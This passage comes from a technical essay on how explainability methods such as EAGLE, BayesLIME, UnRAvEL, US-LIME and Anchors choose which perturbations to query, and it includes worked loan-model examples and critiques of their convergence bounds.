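The second query at 111 is wasted if the black box is deterministic, because it returns the same number. The surrogate can't account for this because it models the error ε as fresh noise on every query, so it treats a repeat as a second measurement to average with the first. After the repeat, 111 scores 0.43 and a mask with one feature off scores 0.51, so the third query goes to a mask with one feature off.

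A stronger prior makes such repeats more likely. In their experiments, Chugh and colleagues replace the identity matrix in V with d times the identity, where d is the number of features. With three features and the wider kernel, this change makes the rule query 111 three times in a row before it queries any other mask. Removing masks from the pool once the explainer has queried them would prevent this, but EAGLE's published algorithm draws a new pool each round and doesn't exclude masks it has already queried. The problem is smaller for images because a pool of coin-toss masks over 20 super-pixels almost never contains the unaltered image.

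### BALD: the same gain, seen from the output

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced a widely used acquisition rule called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Its formula looks different from EAGLE's:

- Expected information gain: H(φ) − E[H(φ | y)]
- BALD: H(y) − E[H(y | φ)]

Here H is entropy, y is the black box's unknown output at the candidate, and all terms are conditional on the queries so far. Expected information gain measures how much the output would reveal about the coefficients φ, while BALD measures how much the coefficients would reveal about the output. Both are the *mutual information* between φ and y, which is symmetric, so they always give the same number.

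Computing expected information gain directly requires a new posterior for every candidate and every output it might produce. BALD rewrites the formula so that it needs only the current posterior and uses the entropy of a single output, which is much easier to compute than the entropy of a long list of parameters. A candidate scores highly when the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible set of coefficients gives a confident prediction, which means that the sets make different predictions.

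For the linear surrogate, both terms are simple. The output at z has variance σ²(zᵀVz + 1/π(z)). If φ were known, only the noise would remain, with variance σ²/π(z). The entropy of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the difference is

½ log[(zᵀVz + 1/π(z)) / (1/π(z))] = ½ log(1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

This is the same as EAGLE's gain. For candidate B in the loan example, the two variances are 2.67σ² and 2σ², a ratio of 4/3. Calculating from the coefficients gives the same ratio, because querying B raises the determinant of V⁻¹ from 3 to 4.

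BALD also shows that π(z) enters through the noise term. Houlsby and colleagues discuss an older rule, *maximum entropy sampling*, which keeps H(y) and drops the second term. This is harmless when the noise is equal everywhere, because the second term is then the same for all candidates. When the noise varies, the rule doesn't separate uncertainty about the coefficients from noise in the output, so it may keep querying the noisy regions.

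Focused sampling is a form of maximum entropy sampling, applied to a model whose noise varies. In deriving the predictive variance, Slack and colleagues give a new output noise of variance σ², although their own model assigns it σ²/π(z), so the formula contains a 1 rather than 1/π(z). The inconsistency helps, because with 1/π(z) distant candidates would score higher simply for being distant. In the loan example, E would lead B by 5.17 to 2.67 instead of 2.17 to 1.67. With the 1, focused sampling ranks candidates by the information they would give to a surrogate that weights all outputs equally.

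### The link to D-optimal design

In statistics, a *D-optimal* design places the measurements for a linear model so that the determinant of the coefficients' covariance matrix is as small as possible. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible coefficients. *A brief note on the Bayesian D-optimality criterion* (Alexanderian, 2022) gives a short derivation of the well-known fact that, for linear models with normal priors and noise, this is the same as maximising expected information gain. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which presents design software, states that active learning by expected information gain is equivalent to extending an existing dataset D-optimally. EAGLE's rule extends its dataset in this way, one perturbation at a time, for a regression weighted by the locality kernel.

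Without the prior, V doesn't exist until the explainer has made at least as many queries as there are features. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that Bayesian criteria avoid this requirement. EAGLE can therefore start ranking candidates after 10 seed queries on an image with 50 super-pixels.

The same review describes a 1960 result by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that helps explain why focused sampling's heuristic is sensible. If a design can divide its measurements among points in any proportions, the D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance. Querying where the prediction is most uncertain is therefore closely related to shrinking the ellipsoid of coefficients, provided that both use the same noise model.

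The volume of the ellipsoid may not be the best quantity for an explainer to minimise. *A-optimal* designs instead minimise the total variance of the coefficients. Suppose income's coefficient has a variance of 1, debt's has a variance of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Halving either variance reduces the entropy by the same amount, ½ log 2, but halving income's reduces the total variance by 0.5, while halving debt's reduces it by only 0.05. An A-optimal design would therefore prioritise reducing income's variance.

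*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a broader objection to BALD, which is that uncertainty about parameters can differ from uncertainty about predictions. Reducing uncertainty about predictions requires specifying the inputs one wants predictions for, which BALD does not do. The objection has less force than usual in local explanation, because users read the surrogate's coefficients. But fidelity depends on the surrogate's predictions, so an *I-optimal* design, which minimises the average prediction variance over a chosen region, would more directly target the part of the surrogate's error that comes from too few queries.

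### Why can a batch contain near-duplicates?

The derivation of EAGLE's rule assumes that the explainer rescores the remaining candidates after adding each perturbation, but the algorithm adds perturbations in batches. In Chugh and colleagues' experiments, it starts with 10 seeds, then in each round draws 1,000 candidates and queries the 10 with the highest scores before updating V, up to a total of 500 queries. All 10 scores are computed from the same V, so none reflects the other nine queries. If one direction is especially uncertain, several candidates in nearly that direction can fill the batch, even though querying the first would have removed much of the uncertainty.

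In the three-feature example with the wider kernel, suppose the explainer has queried 111 and now chooses a batch of three masks. The masks 110, 101 and 011 each score 0.80, but so does every additional copy of 110 in the pool. The three different masks yield a joint gain of 0.88 nats, while three copies of 110 yield 0.61. The lower figure assumes that repeated outputs carry independent noise. If the black box is deterministic, the second and third copies add no information.

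Adding up individual scores to choose a batch counts shared information more than once. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the problem in *BatchBALD* on a set of handwritten digits to which they had added near-copies of every image. Taking the 10 images with the highest BALD scores in each round did worse than choosing images at random. They instead scored the batch jointly, building it one image at a time and choosing each image for the information it adds to those already in the batch. They proved that this greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the joint information in the best possible batch.

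Choosing the batch partly at random is a remedy that takes less computation. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, observe that current scores only roughly predict the scores after the next few queries, and predict them less well as the batch grows. They therefore draw the batch at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. One version uses a softmax, as focused sampling does. A very low temperature reproduces the top-scoring batch, and a very high one gives uniform draws. In their tests on neural networks, this method beat the top-scoring batch with almost no extra computation. It can still select near-duplicates, but a batch full of them is less likely. On this point, focused sampling's design is arguably better than EAGLE's.

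For a linear surrogate, though, the proper solution is also cheap. Joint scoring is expensive for neural networks, where the possible outputs multiply with every image in the batch. Here V doesn't depend on the outputs, so the explainer can update it after each pick without querying the black box:

V⁺ = V − π(z) Vz zᵀV / (1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

With 20 features, this changes a 20-by-20 matrix. The explainer can pick the best candidate, update V and score the pool again until it has 10 perturbations, then send all 10 to the black box together. In the three-feature example, updating V after picking 110 lowers the score of a second 110 from 0.80 to 0.44, so the batch becomes 110, 101 and 011.

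In *EAGLE*, a plain-language account of their method, Chugh, Prasad and Shah list batch selection that accounts for redundancy as future work. Their published experiments vary prior strength, pool size and the number of super-pixels, but not batch size, so it is unclear how much information EAGLE loses by taking the top 10 perturbations.

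## Do these rules learn from the black box's answers?

EAGLE's rule does not learn from the black box's answers, and focused sampling learns from them only slightly. Both score candidates with the posterior covariance V, which depends on the queried perturbations and their weights but not on the black box's outputs.

In the loan example, after queries A, C and D, EAGLE's rule scored B at 0.33 and E at 0.29. If the bank's model had returned 0.10 for A instead of 0.64, neither score would have changed. The scores would also have been the same if the answers had come from another bank's model or from a program that returned random numbers.

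An implementation of EAGLE could therefore choose all 500 perturbations before querying the black box, then send them in one call, as LIME does. The published algorithm instead queries the black box after each round.

The same sequence could be reused for many instances. For images, LIME always represents the instance as the all-ones mask, and a sample's weight depends only on how many super-pixels are off. The selection problem is therefore the same for two photographs with 50 super-pixels each, and one stored set of 500 masks would work for both.

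EAGLE's rule is still active in a narrower sense, because each round depends on the earlier queries. But it can't search for interesting behaviour in the black box. Chugh and colleagues point out that EAGLE's 100 perturbations on a two-dimensional toy dataset cover both sides of the decision boundary. The rule has no information about where that boundary is, but well-spread perturbations around an instance near a boundary will usually land on both sides of it anyway.

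One of their measures of sampling quality, *D-efficiency*, has the same limitation. It is (|V₀|/|V|)^(1/d), where V₀ is the covariance matrix before any query and d is the number of features. Computing it doesn't require running the black box, so a high value is no evidence that the surrogate fits.

### What do the outputs change in focused sampling?

In focused sampling, the black box's outputs affect the predictive variance only through s², which estimates how badly the surrogate fits. A larger s² increases the differences in variance between candidates but doesn't change their ranking.

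The scaling affects which point is picked because Slack and colleagues pass the variances through a softmax. In the loan example after A, C and D, with a temperature of 0.01, the procedure picks E over B 66% of the time. If all the recorded changes from 0.60 had been twice as large, s² would be four times as large and the procedure would pick E 94% of the time. If they had been half as large, it would pick E 54% of the time, and no set of outputs would make B more likely to be picked than E.

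So a poor fit makes the procedure more selective, but it doesn't direct queries to where the fit is poor. Suppose the explainer has queried both A and B and found that a fall in income matters ten times as much as a rise. A person would probably try a smaller fall next, to find where the drop begins, but this result doesn't lead either rule to favor that query.

The black box's outputs can also determine how many queries the explainer makes, because BayesLIME's stopping rule uses credible intervals whose width depends on s². Slack and colleagues use s² from an initial 200 perturbations to estimate how many more an explanation needs. At the loosest precision they tried, the estimates for images of the handwritten digit 4 ranged from 200 to 5,000.

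Statisticians have long known that linear models behave this way. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat linear problems separately from nonlinear ones, where the best design depends on the parameters the experiment is meant to estimate. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, derived a logarithmic gain like EAGLE's for a wider class of models, including neural networks. His formula uses the sensitivity of the prediction to each parameter. That sensitivity is z in a linear surrogate, but in a neural network it changes as new outputs change the fit.

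### UnRAvEL: refitting a Gaussian process

*Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) introduced UnRAvEL, which replaces the linear surrogate with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal. Its covariance function, k(x, x′), specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. (This function is also called a kernel, but it is separate from the locality kernel π.) The covariance usually falls with distance at a rate set by a *length-scale*. A long length-scale describes a black box whose output changes slowly as the input changes.

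After n queries, the process's uncertainty about the output at x is the square root of

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ kₙ(x)

Here kₙ(x) lists the covariances between x and the queried inputs, and K contains the covariances among those inputs. Like the formula for V, this one contains no outputs. Krause and Guestrin (2007) show in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* that choosing measurements one at a time therefore has no advantage over fixing them all in advance if the covariance function's parameters are known. If the parameters are unknown, early measurements can help estimate them and so improve the later choices.

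UnRAvEL belongs to the second case, because it re-estimates the parameters from the outputs as it goes:

1. Query the instance x₀ and fit the Gaussian process to that one output.
2. Find the input x with the highest score, searching within one standard deviation of the instance on each feature.
3. Query the black box at x, refit the process, and return to step 2.

The score is

−‖x − x₀ − σ̄ε/log n‖ + σₙ(x)

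where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the features in the training data and ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The point x₀ + σ̄ε/log n is a random *target* near the instance. The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards uncertainty. (Since log 1 is zero, the count n has to start at 2.)

The outputs influence the choice through the length-scales, and each feature can have its own length-scale. If the loan model's output turns out to change quickly with income, income's length-scale gets shorter. Uncertainty then rises faster along the income direction, so the score favours inputs with a different income.

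This helps find which features matter but is less useful for finding where they matter. The usual covariance functions apply one length-scale to a feature everywhere, so the sharp drop in the loan model's output below the applicant's income would also shorten income's length-scale above that level, where the output is nearly flat.

Saini and Prasad considered a rule that uses the outputs more directly. This standard rule, called *upper confidence bound*, adds the predicted output to the uncertainty. On a one-feature test function, it sampled widely at first and then settled at the function's optimum. That is useful to an engineer looking for the best design, but an explainer needs samples near a given instance, so UnRAvEL's score leaves out the predicted output.

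### When does the uncertainty term matter?

This example considers only income, with the instance at 0 and no other point queried so far. The covariance function is s² exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs, ℓ is the length-scale, and s is the typical size of the black box's variation. The random target is at 0.30 and s = 1. The score is highest at the target when ℓ = 2, but at about 0.47 when ℓ = 0.5, because the extra uncertainty there outweighs the extra distance from the target.

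The first result follows from a general limit on how fast σₙ can rise. For this covariance function, σₙ rises by at most s/ℓ per unit of distance, however many queries the explainer has made, while the penalty grows by exactly 1. If s is smaller than every feature's length-scale and the target is inside the search region, the best choice is therefore always the target. Earlier queries and their outputs then don't affect the choice, and UnRAvEL draws at random from a distribution that narrows around the instance. Saini and Prasad use a Matérn covariance function alongside a linear one. For the two most common Matérn functions, the limit is 1.3 or 1.7 times as high.

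The score adds a distance between inputs to an uncertainty about outputs, so its balance depends on the units of both. A loan model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so s is unlikely to be much above 0.5, while a length-scale of 1 or more is ordinary for standardised features. The uncertainty term would therefore often have no effect. If the bank reported percentages instead, s would be 100 times as large and the uncertainty term would dominate. Software can standardise the outputs before fitting the process, which removes the difference between probabilities and percentages, but the weight of 1 on each term is still arbitrary. Saini and Prasad present the lack of parameters to tune as an advantage over LIME, but I think the choice of units is effectively such a parameter.

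As n grows, the samples move towards the instance because the random target gets closer to it and σₙ falls, which reduces the reward for sampling elsewhere. Saini and Prasad expect the samples eventually to coincide with the instance, but the target approaches slowly. For features with a standard deviation of 1, its typical distance from the instance along one feature is 0.43 at n = 10, 0.22 at n = 100 and 0.14 at n = 1,000.

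Chugh and colleagues criticise this pull, arguing that repeatedly choosing points near the instance can bias the sample. (Prasad is an author of both methods.) Queries very close together give little information about the wider neighbourhood, but a user who wants the slope at the instance itself might prefer them.

UnRAvEL makes no extra black-box calls to choose its perturbations. Saini and Prasad's stability tests used 100 samples per explanation, and each sample also helped fit the surrogate. UnRAvEL must make its calls one at a time because each refit can change the next choice. EAGLE does not have to make its calls one at a time.

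The explanation can come from the length-scales, where a shorter length-scale means a more important feature. Length-scales are always positive, so this ranks income and debt but doesn't show the applicant whether more debt helps or hurts. The other option, UnRAvEL-LIME, fits a sparse linear model to the queried perturbations and gives signed coefficients.

### US-LIME: choosing samples near the decision boundary

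A classifier's *decision boundary* is where its predicted class changes. If the bank approves applicants with a probability above 0.5, the boundary consists of the inputs that score exactly 0.5. *US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024) concentrates the perturbations for tabular data near both this boundary and the instance, then fits a linear surrogate to them. Knab and colleagues explain that the method generates its samples first and then focuses on those close to the boundary.

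US-LIME therefore depends on the black box's outputs, and more directly than UnRAvEL. Chugh and colleagues describe US-LIME's selection criterion as based on class probabilities, and the explainer can only get a candidate's class probability by running the black box on that candidate, so selection takes one call per candidate. An explainer that generated 5,000 candidates and kept 500 would make 5,000 calls, whereas each round of EAGLE ranks 1,000 candidates and queries only 10.

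When Chugh and colleagues timed both methods on one dataset, US-LIME took nearly 15 times as long as LIME with the same nominal budget of 500 perturbations. Extra calls to the black box would produce such a gap, but the timings don't separate those calls from other computation.

Once the explainer has made those calls, it could also use all the outputs. Consider a simplified version of US-LIME that queries the five loan perturbations and keeps the three with outputs closest to 0.5:

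| Perturbation | Output | Distance from 0.5 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: income +1, debt +1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C: debt +1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | Yes |
| A: income +1 | 0.64 | 0.14 | Yes |
| D: debt −1 | 0.76 | 0.26 | No |
| B: income −1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | No |

Without a ridge penalty, the three kept perturbations give coefficients of 0.04 for income and −0.16 for debt, whereas all five would give 0.19 and −0.19. The filter discards B, the only perturbation that shows the drop, because the drop puts B's output too far past the boundary.

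A denser set of candidates would do better here. If the output falls linearly from 0.60 to 0.20 as income falls by one unit, it crosses 0.5 a quarter of the way down. Candidates around that point are close to both the boundary and the applicant, and a surrogate fitted to them would capture the steep slope. Focusing on the boundary makes most sense when the user wants to know what would change the decision. For an applicant with a 0.99 probability of approval, the nearest boundary may be too far away for any candidate to be close to both it and the applicant.

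### Anchors: testing rules against each other

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the black box's outputs at every step of its search, but it produces a different kind of explanation. An *anchor* is a rule that is nearly sufficient for the prediction. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule might be that a text containing both "not" and "bad" almost always gets a positive label, whatever the other words are.

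A rule's *precision* is the share of perturbations satisfying it for which the black box predicts the same class as for the instance. Its *coverage* is the share of all perturbations that satisfy it. The search starts with an empty rule, which every perturbation satisfies, and adds one condition at a time, keeping the 10 most precise candidates in each round. Among the rules that reach a precision of 0.95 with high confidence, it returns the one with the greatest coverage.

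The hard part is finding the most precise candidates without testing them all equally. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, and to play it, the explainer draws a perturbation that satisfies the rule, queries the black box, and records whether the predicted class matches that of the original instance.

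An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which rules to test further. In the simplest case, the search needs only the single best rule. KL-LUCB then selects the rule with the highest observed precision and, from the remaining rules, the one whose confidence interval has the highest upper bound. It draws one more sample for each and updates their intervals. It repeats this until the first rule's lower bound is above the second's upper bound, or falls short by no more than a set tolerance. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) gives the formula for an *exploration rate*, which controls the width of the intervals and rises slowly as samples accumulate.

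Suppose the explainer has tested three rules for the loan applicant, each holding one feature at the applicant's value. The intervals below use an exploration rate of 5.

| Feature held fixed | Same decision as the applicant | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 of 50 | 0.72 | |
| Debt | 35 of 50 | | 0.87 |
| Age | 15 of 50 | | 0.52 |

Debt's upper bound exceeds income's lower bound by 0.15, more than the tolerance of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues use, so the next samples go to income and debt. Age gets none, because even its upper bound is well below income's lower bound. If the shares stay the same and the exploration rate hardly changes, the two bounds are 0.78 and 0.83 after 100 samples each. The gap is now within the tolerance, so the algorithm selects income.

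This is learning from outputs in the full sense, since the method would use its later queries to test different rules if the black box were different. With Ribeiro and colleagues' settings, the selected rule's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's with a probability of at least 95%. The method discards some information because it records only whether the class matches, so outputs of 0.44 and 0.20 both count as a rejection.

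This search uses all of its black-box calls to select a rule, and the number of calls isn't fixed in advance. Distinguishing two rules with nearly equal precision can take many samples, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising the tolerance or limiting the number of samples. Seldon's software implementation, the *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base* module, draws samples in batches of 100 by default. It also uses 10,000 samples to estimate coverage, but these need no black-box calls because coverage depends only on whether a perturbation satisfies the rule.

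Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) write in *MAnchors* that a complete search takes thousands of calls. Their method also learns from the outputs for earlier instances. It stores a short, general rule from each search, adapts it when a similar instance comes up, and continues the search from there. For sentiment predictions by the language model Llama 3 8B, this cut the number of samples by 87%. The average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

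The table compares what each method uses to choose its queries. "Extra calls" are black-box calls whose outputs are not used to fit the surrogate.

| Method | Position relative to the instance | Earlier queries | Black-box outputs | Extra calls for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Only if the sampler is centred on the instance | No | No | None |
| Focused sampling | Only through the candidate pool | Yes, through V | Only how strongly it prefers uncertain candidates, and when to stop | None |
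| EAGLE | Yes, through the weight π(z) | Yes, through V | No | None |
| UnRAvEL | Yes, through distance from a random target near the instance | Yes, through σₙ | Yes, through the refitted covariance parameters | None |
| US-LIME | Yes | No | Yes, each candidate's own class probability | One for each candidate it rejects |
| Anchors | Through the perturbation distribution and the rule's conditions | Yes, the number of samples per rule | Yes, whether each class matches | No linear surrogate; all calls go to selection, often thousands |

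## What does each approach assume about the black box?

Fixed-distribution sampling assumes almost nothing about the black box. The user defines a neighbourhood by choosing a sampling distribution and a locality kernel. As queries accumulate, the coefficients approach those of the best linear fit over that neighbourhood, even if that fit describes the black box badly. Agarwal and colleagues proved their bound on the number of queries for any black box whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, which includes every model that outputs probabilities.

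Acquisition rules also assume a model of the black box. BayesLIME and EAGLE assume a linear model with independent noise, and UnRAvEL assumes a Gaussian process. If the model is right, the choice of perturbations affects only how fast the coefficients approach their true values. If no surrogate of the chosen form matches the black box near the instance (misspecification), the choice also affects which values the coefficients approach.

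### Lack of fit as noise

Most black boxes are deterministic, so the noise term ε in the Bayesian surrogate is lack of fit, which is a fixed function of the perturbation z. This error is usually similar at neighbouring perturbations, so it doesn't average out as independent noise would.

The difference matters for the proof by Slack and colleagues that the coefficients converge to the "true" feature importances. The proof writes the outputs as a linear function plus ε and relies on ε averaging to zero. If ε is a fixed mismatch, it has to average to zero over the perturbations the explainer queries. This holds for random draws, as long as "true" means the best linear fit over the same distribution, because least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every feature. The proof assumes masks with each feature on half the time, so it covers random sampling. If an acquisition rule changes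 the distribution, the remaining error is generally correlated with the features, and the coefficients converge to different values.

Chugh and colleagues separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which more queries can reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which they can't. They argue that an acquisition rule should target only epistemic uncertainty. But a deterministic black box has no aleatoric uncertainty. The variation that the surrogate treats as noise comes from the black box's curvature, kinks and feature interactions, all of which more queries could reveal.

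### Smoothness

UnRAvEL assumes that the black box gives similar outputs for nearby inputs, and the length-scale of its Gaussian process describes how quickly that similarity fades with distance. The black box doesn't have to be linear, because a Gaussian process can fit curves. The smoothness assumption is reasonable for many neural networks but doubtful for a forest of decision trees, whose output is constant over small blocks of inputs and jumps between them.

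Suppose UnRAvEL has queried two incomes half a standard deviation apart, and the loan model gave similar outputs. With a length-scale of 1, a typical output variation of 0.5 and the squared-exponential covariance function, the process's uncertainty halfway between them is only about 0.02. A forest could easily have a narrow income band there in which the output differs by 0.2. Nothing in the score would draw a query to that band. (The Matérn functions that UnRAvEL uses allow rougher outputs, which makes the problem smaller.)

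### EAGLE's bound on information

Chugh and colleagues support EAGLE with a lemma, a theorem and a corollary. The lemma concerns the scores of the perturbations that the explainer queries. If every perturbation has length at most 1 and weight at most 1, and V starts as the identity matrix, then after t queries with d features

Σ π(z) zᵀVz ≤ 2d · log(1 + t/d)

where each score uses the V from just before that query. In shorthand, cumulative information gain is O(d log t).

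The proof has three steps. First, each query multiplies the determinant of V⁻¹ by one plus the score. Second, since a score can't exceed 1, the logarithm of that factor is at least half the score, so the scores sum to at most twice the logarithm of the determinant. Third, each query adds at most 1 to the trace of V⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries), and for a given trace the determinant is largest when the matrix is equally large in all directions, which gives the right-hand side.

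The proof of the bound doesn't use the fact that EAGLE picks the highest-scoring candidate, so the bound holds for any sequence of perturbations that meets the two limits, including random draws. It is an upper bound on a quantity that EAGLE is designed to make large, so it limits what any sampler can achieve but doesn't guarantee that EAGLE achieves much. The table gives the total information gain from 500 queries with ten features, when every perturbation has length 1 and weight 1.

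| Perturbations | Total gain in nats |
|---|---|
| The same perturbation 500 times | 3.1 |
| Random directions | 19.6 |
| 50 queries along each of the ten axes | 19.7 |
| Upper limit from the lemma's proof | 19.7 |

In this setting, an acquisition rule can gain almost nothing over random directions. The weights can change that, as the next guarantee shows. But even if a sampler gathers information twice as fast in every direction, its lead levels off at only (d/2) log 2 nats, or about 3.5 nats with ten features.

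The lemma doesn't predict logarithmic growth in D-efficiency, although Chugh and colleagues see that growth in their plots. D-efficiency undoes the logarithm, and the lemma's proof limits it to 1 + t/d, which is linear in t. This limit falls as d rises, for random draws as much as for EAGLE, which may partly explain why D-efficiency fell in their tests when they cut images into more super-pixels.

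### EAGLE's bound on queries

The theorem concerns the coefficients themselves. It assumes that the black box's output is exactly φ*ᵀz plus independent normal noise with variance σ², where φ* is the true explanation. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the distance between φ̂ and φ* is then at most

σ · √(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))

plus a term from the prior. The distance here counts errors more heavily in directions where the explainer has more information.

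To turn this into a number of queries, the corollary adds an assumption about the information matrix, which is the sum of π(z)zzᵀ over the queries. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the explainer knows about the direction it has explored least. If that eigenvalue is at least κt after t queries, then the coefficients are within ν of the truth once t reaches the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / (κν²)

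EAGLE chooses perturbations without using the black box's outputs. This helps the proof, which assumes that the noise is independent of the chosen perturbations. That assumption would fail if each query depended on earlier outputs.

The theorem assumes that the black box is linear. If a linear model is also deterministic, σ is zero, and without a ridge penalty any d linearly independent perturbations give the coefficients exactly, so random draws would be enough and an acquisition rule would be unnecessary. If the model isn't linear, there is no φ* of the kind the theorem describes. The guarantee is therefore informative only for a linear model with random noise in its outputs, and few of the models that people want explained are like that.

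Even if its assumptions hold, the corollary doesn't show that active sampling is inherently better than random sampling. Chugh and colleagues assume that the information matrix grows at rate κ but don't prove this for EAGLE's acquisition rule, and random draws can satisfy the same assumption. An acquisition rule can improve the bound only by raising κ.

When perturbations have length at most 1, κ can't exceed 1/d, so the number of queries grows at least as fast as d², although Chugh and colleagues describe the growth as linear. Random directions with equal weights reach this limit in the long run. Masks are longer vectors, and their κ needn't shrink as d grows. For a surrogate without an intercept, the table compares coin-toss masks over 20 super-pixels with the best possible selection of masks.

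| Kernel | κ, coin-toss masks | κ, best selection | Super-pixels on in the best masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.26 | 10 |
| LIME library default | 0.13 | 0.18 | 14 |
| exp(−k/σ²) with k super-pixels off, σ = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 19 |

Perfect selection would reduce the number of queries in the bound by about 5% without a kernel and by about 30% with the library's default kernel. With the narrow kernel, it would reduce the number by a factor of nearly 190, because masks drawn by coin toss almost never get much weight from that kernel. GLIME's sampling distribution, which already includes the kernel, gives a κ of about 0.20 without an acquisition rule.

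### A cubic black box

The effect of misspecification is easiest to see when we explain a one-feature black box, f(z) = z³, at x₀ = 0 with a line through the origin. For any set of queries, the least-squares slope is the weighted average of z⁴ divided by the weighted average of z².

First suppose that the neighbourhood is the interval from −1 to 1 and there is no kernel. Over uniform draws, z⁴ averages 1/5 and z² averages 1/3, so the slope approaches 0.6. For an acquisition rule with one feature, zᵀVz is V times z², which is largest at the two ends regardless of earlier queries. EAGLE's rule therefore queries −1 and 1 repeatedly, as does focused sampling at a low temperature. The outputs there are −1 and 1, so the slope is 1. Both slopes differ from the derivative of the black box at the instance, which is 0.

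| Line | Slope | Mean squared error on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to uniform draws | 0.6 | 0.023 |
| Fitted to the endpoints | 1 | 0.076 |
| Tangent at the instance | 0 | 0.143 |

The line through the endpoints has more than three times the error of the line from uniform draws, and further queries at the endpoints won't reduce that error. Choosing queries from a pool of candidates hardly helps, because if each round draws 1,000 uniform candidates and queries the best ten, nearly all queries still land within 0.01 of an endpoint.

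The credible interval doesn't reveal the error either. After 100 endpoint queries with a ridge penalty of 1, BayesLIME's formulas give a slope of 0.99 and a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.01. The interval is narrow because the line passes almost exactly through every output it was fitted to. With 100 uniform draws, the interval is wider, typically from about 0.53 to 0.64, and contains the correct slope of 0.6.

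Each of the three slopes is a weighted average of the derivative, 3z², so none is simply wrong. The slope between the endpoints weights the whole interval equally, the slope from uniform draws gives more weight to the middle, and the tangent uses the derivative at one point. A user of fixed sampling chooses the weights by choosing a neighbourhood, whereas under an acquisition rule they are a by-product of sampling where a linear model would learn fastest.

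#### With a kernel

EAGLE's factor π(z) limits the gap between active and fixed sampling. With the kernel exp(−z²/w²) and a neighbourhood that covers the whole line, weighted uniform draws give a slope of 1.5w². This agrees with the result of Agarwal and colleagues that normal draws recover the average gradient, since the gradient 3z² averages 1.5w² under a normal distribution with variance w²/2. EAGLE's score peaks one kernel width from the instance, so it queries −w and w and gives a slope of w². Again, more queries do not close the gap.

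The fidelity gap is much smaller here, with the kernel-weighted squared error of EAGLE's line about 17% above the minimum, compared with 233% in the example without a kernel. EAGLE's slope is also closer to the derivative at the instance, which some users would prefer. Focused sampling at a low temperature would instead query the farthest candidates in the pool.

With one feature, EAGLE's rule amounts to a textbook numerical derivative, the difference between the outputs at x₀ + w and x₀ − w divided by 2w. This is sensible for a smooth function but can go badly wrong for a black box with jumps. Suppose the output is 0 near the instance, 1 above some threshold and −1 below the matching negative threshold. The table shows the slope, in units of 1/w, for two positions of the threshold.

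| Threshold | Weighted uniform draws | EAGLE's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8w | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1.2w | 0.27 | 0 |

Moving the threshold slightly outwards roughly halves the fixed-sampling slope. EAGLE's slope falls from 1 to 0, because all of its queries are at one distance and the jump is now beyond that distance. In a real run, the seeds and the spread of the pool would make this drop less sharp, and with many features the queries wouldn't all be at one distance.

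UnRAvEL has a different problem with the cubic. When its uncertainty term has no effect, it samples from a normal distribution whose standard deviation at the nth query is 1/log n for a feature of unit spread. An unweighted line fitted to samples drawn around the hundredth query has a slope of about 0.14, compared with about 0.06 around the thousandth. The slope moves closer to the derivative with more queries, so users with different query budgets are in effect explaining different neighbourhoods.

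### Importance weights

A standard fix is to let the rule oversample some perturbations and correct for this when fitting the surrogate. If the rule picks a perturbation twice as often as the neighbourhood distribution would, the black box's output for that perturbation gets half the weight. These *importance weights* multiply the locality weights.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the correction for a fixed pool of N candidates, from which the learner takes M without replacement. Ordinary importance weights are biased in that setting because the pool shrinks after each pick. Their preferred estimator, LURE, gives the m-th pick the weight

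1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the rule made that pick. The weight averages 1 at every position in the sequence. If the picks are uniform, all the weights are exactly 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction can harm large neural networks, for which the bias sometimes acts as a useful regulariser. In linear regression, though, it gave better estimates of the parameters with less data, and a local surrogate is a linear regression.

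Weighting works only if every candidate has some chance of selection. Focused sampling meets this condition because it draws from a softmax. In the loan example at a temperature of 0.01, it picks E over B 66% of the time, so E would get a weight of 0.76 and B a weight of 1.47. BayesLIME's published algorithm doesn't apply such weights, although Slack and colleagues checked empirically for bias and found little. EAGLE always takes the top ten candidates, so every other candidate has no chance of selection, and weighting can't replace outputs that the explainer never collects.

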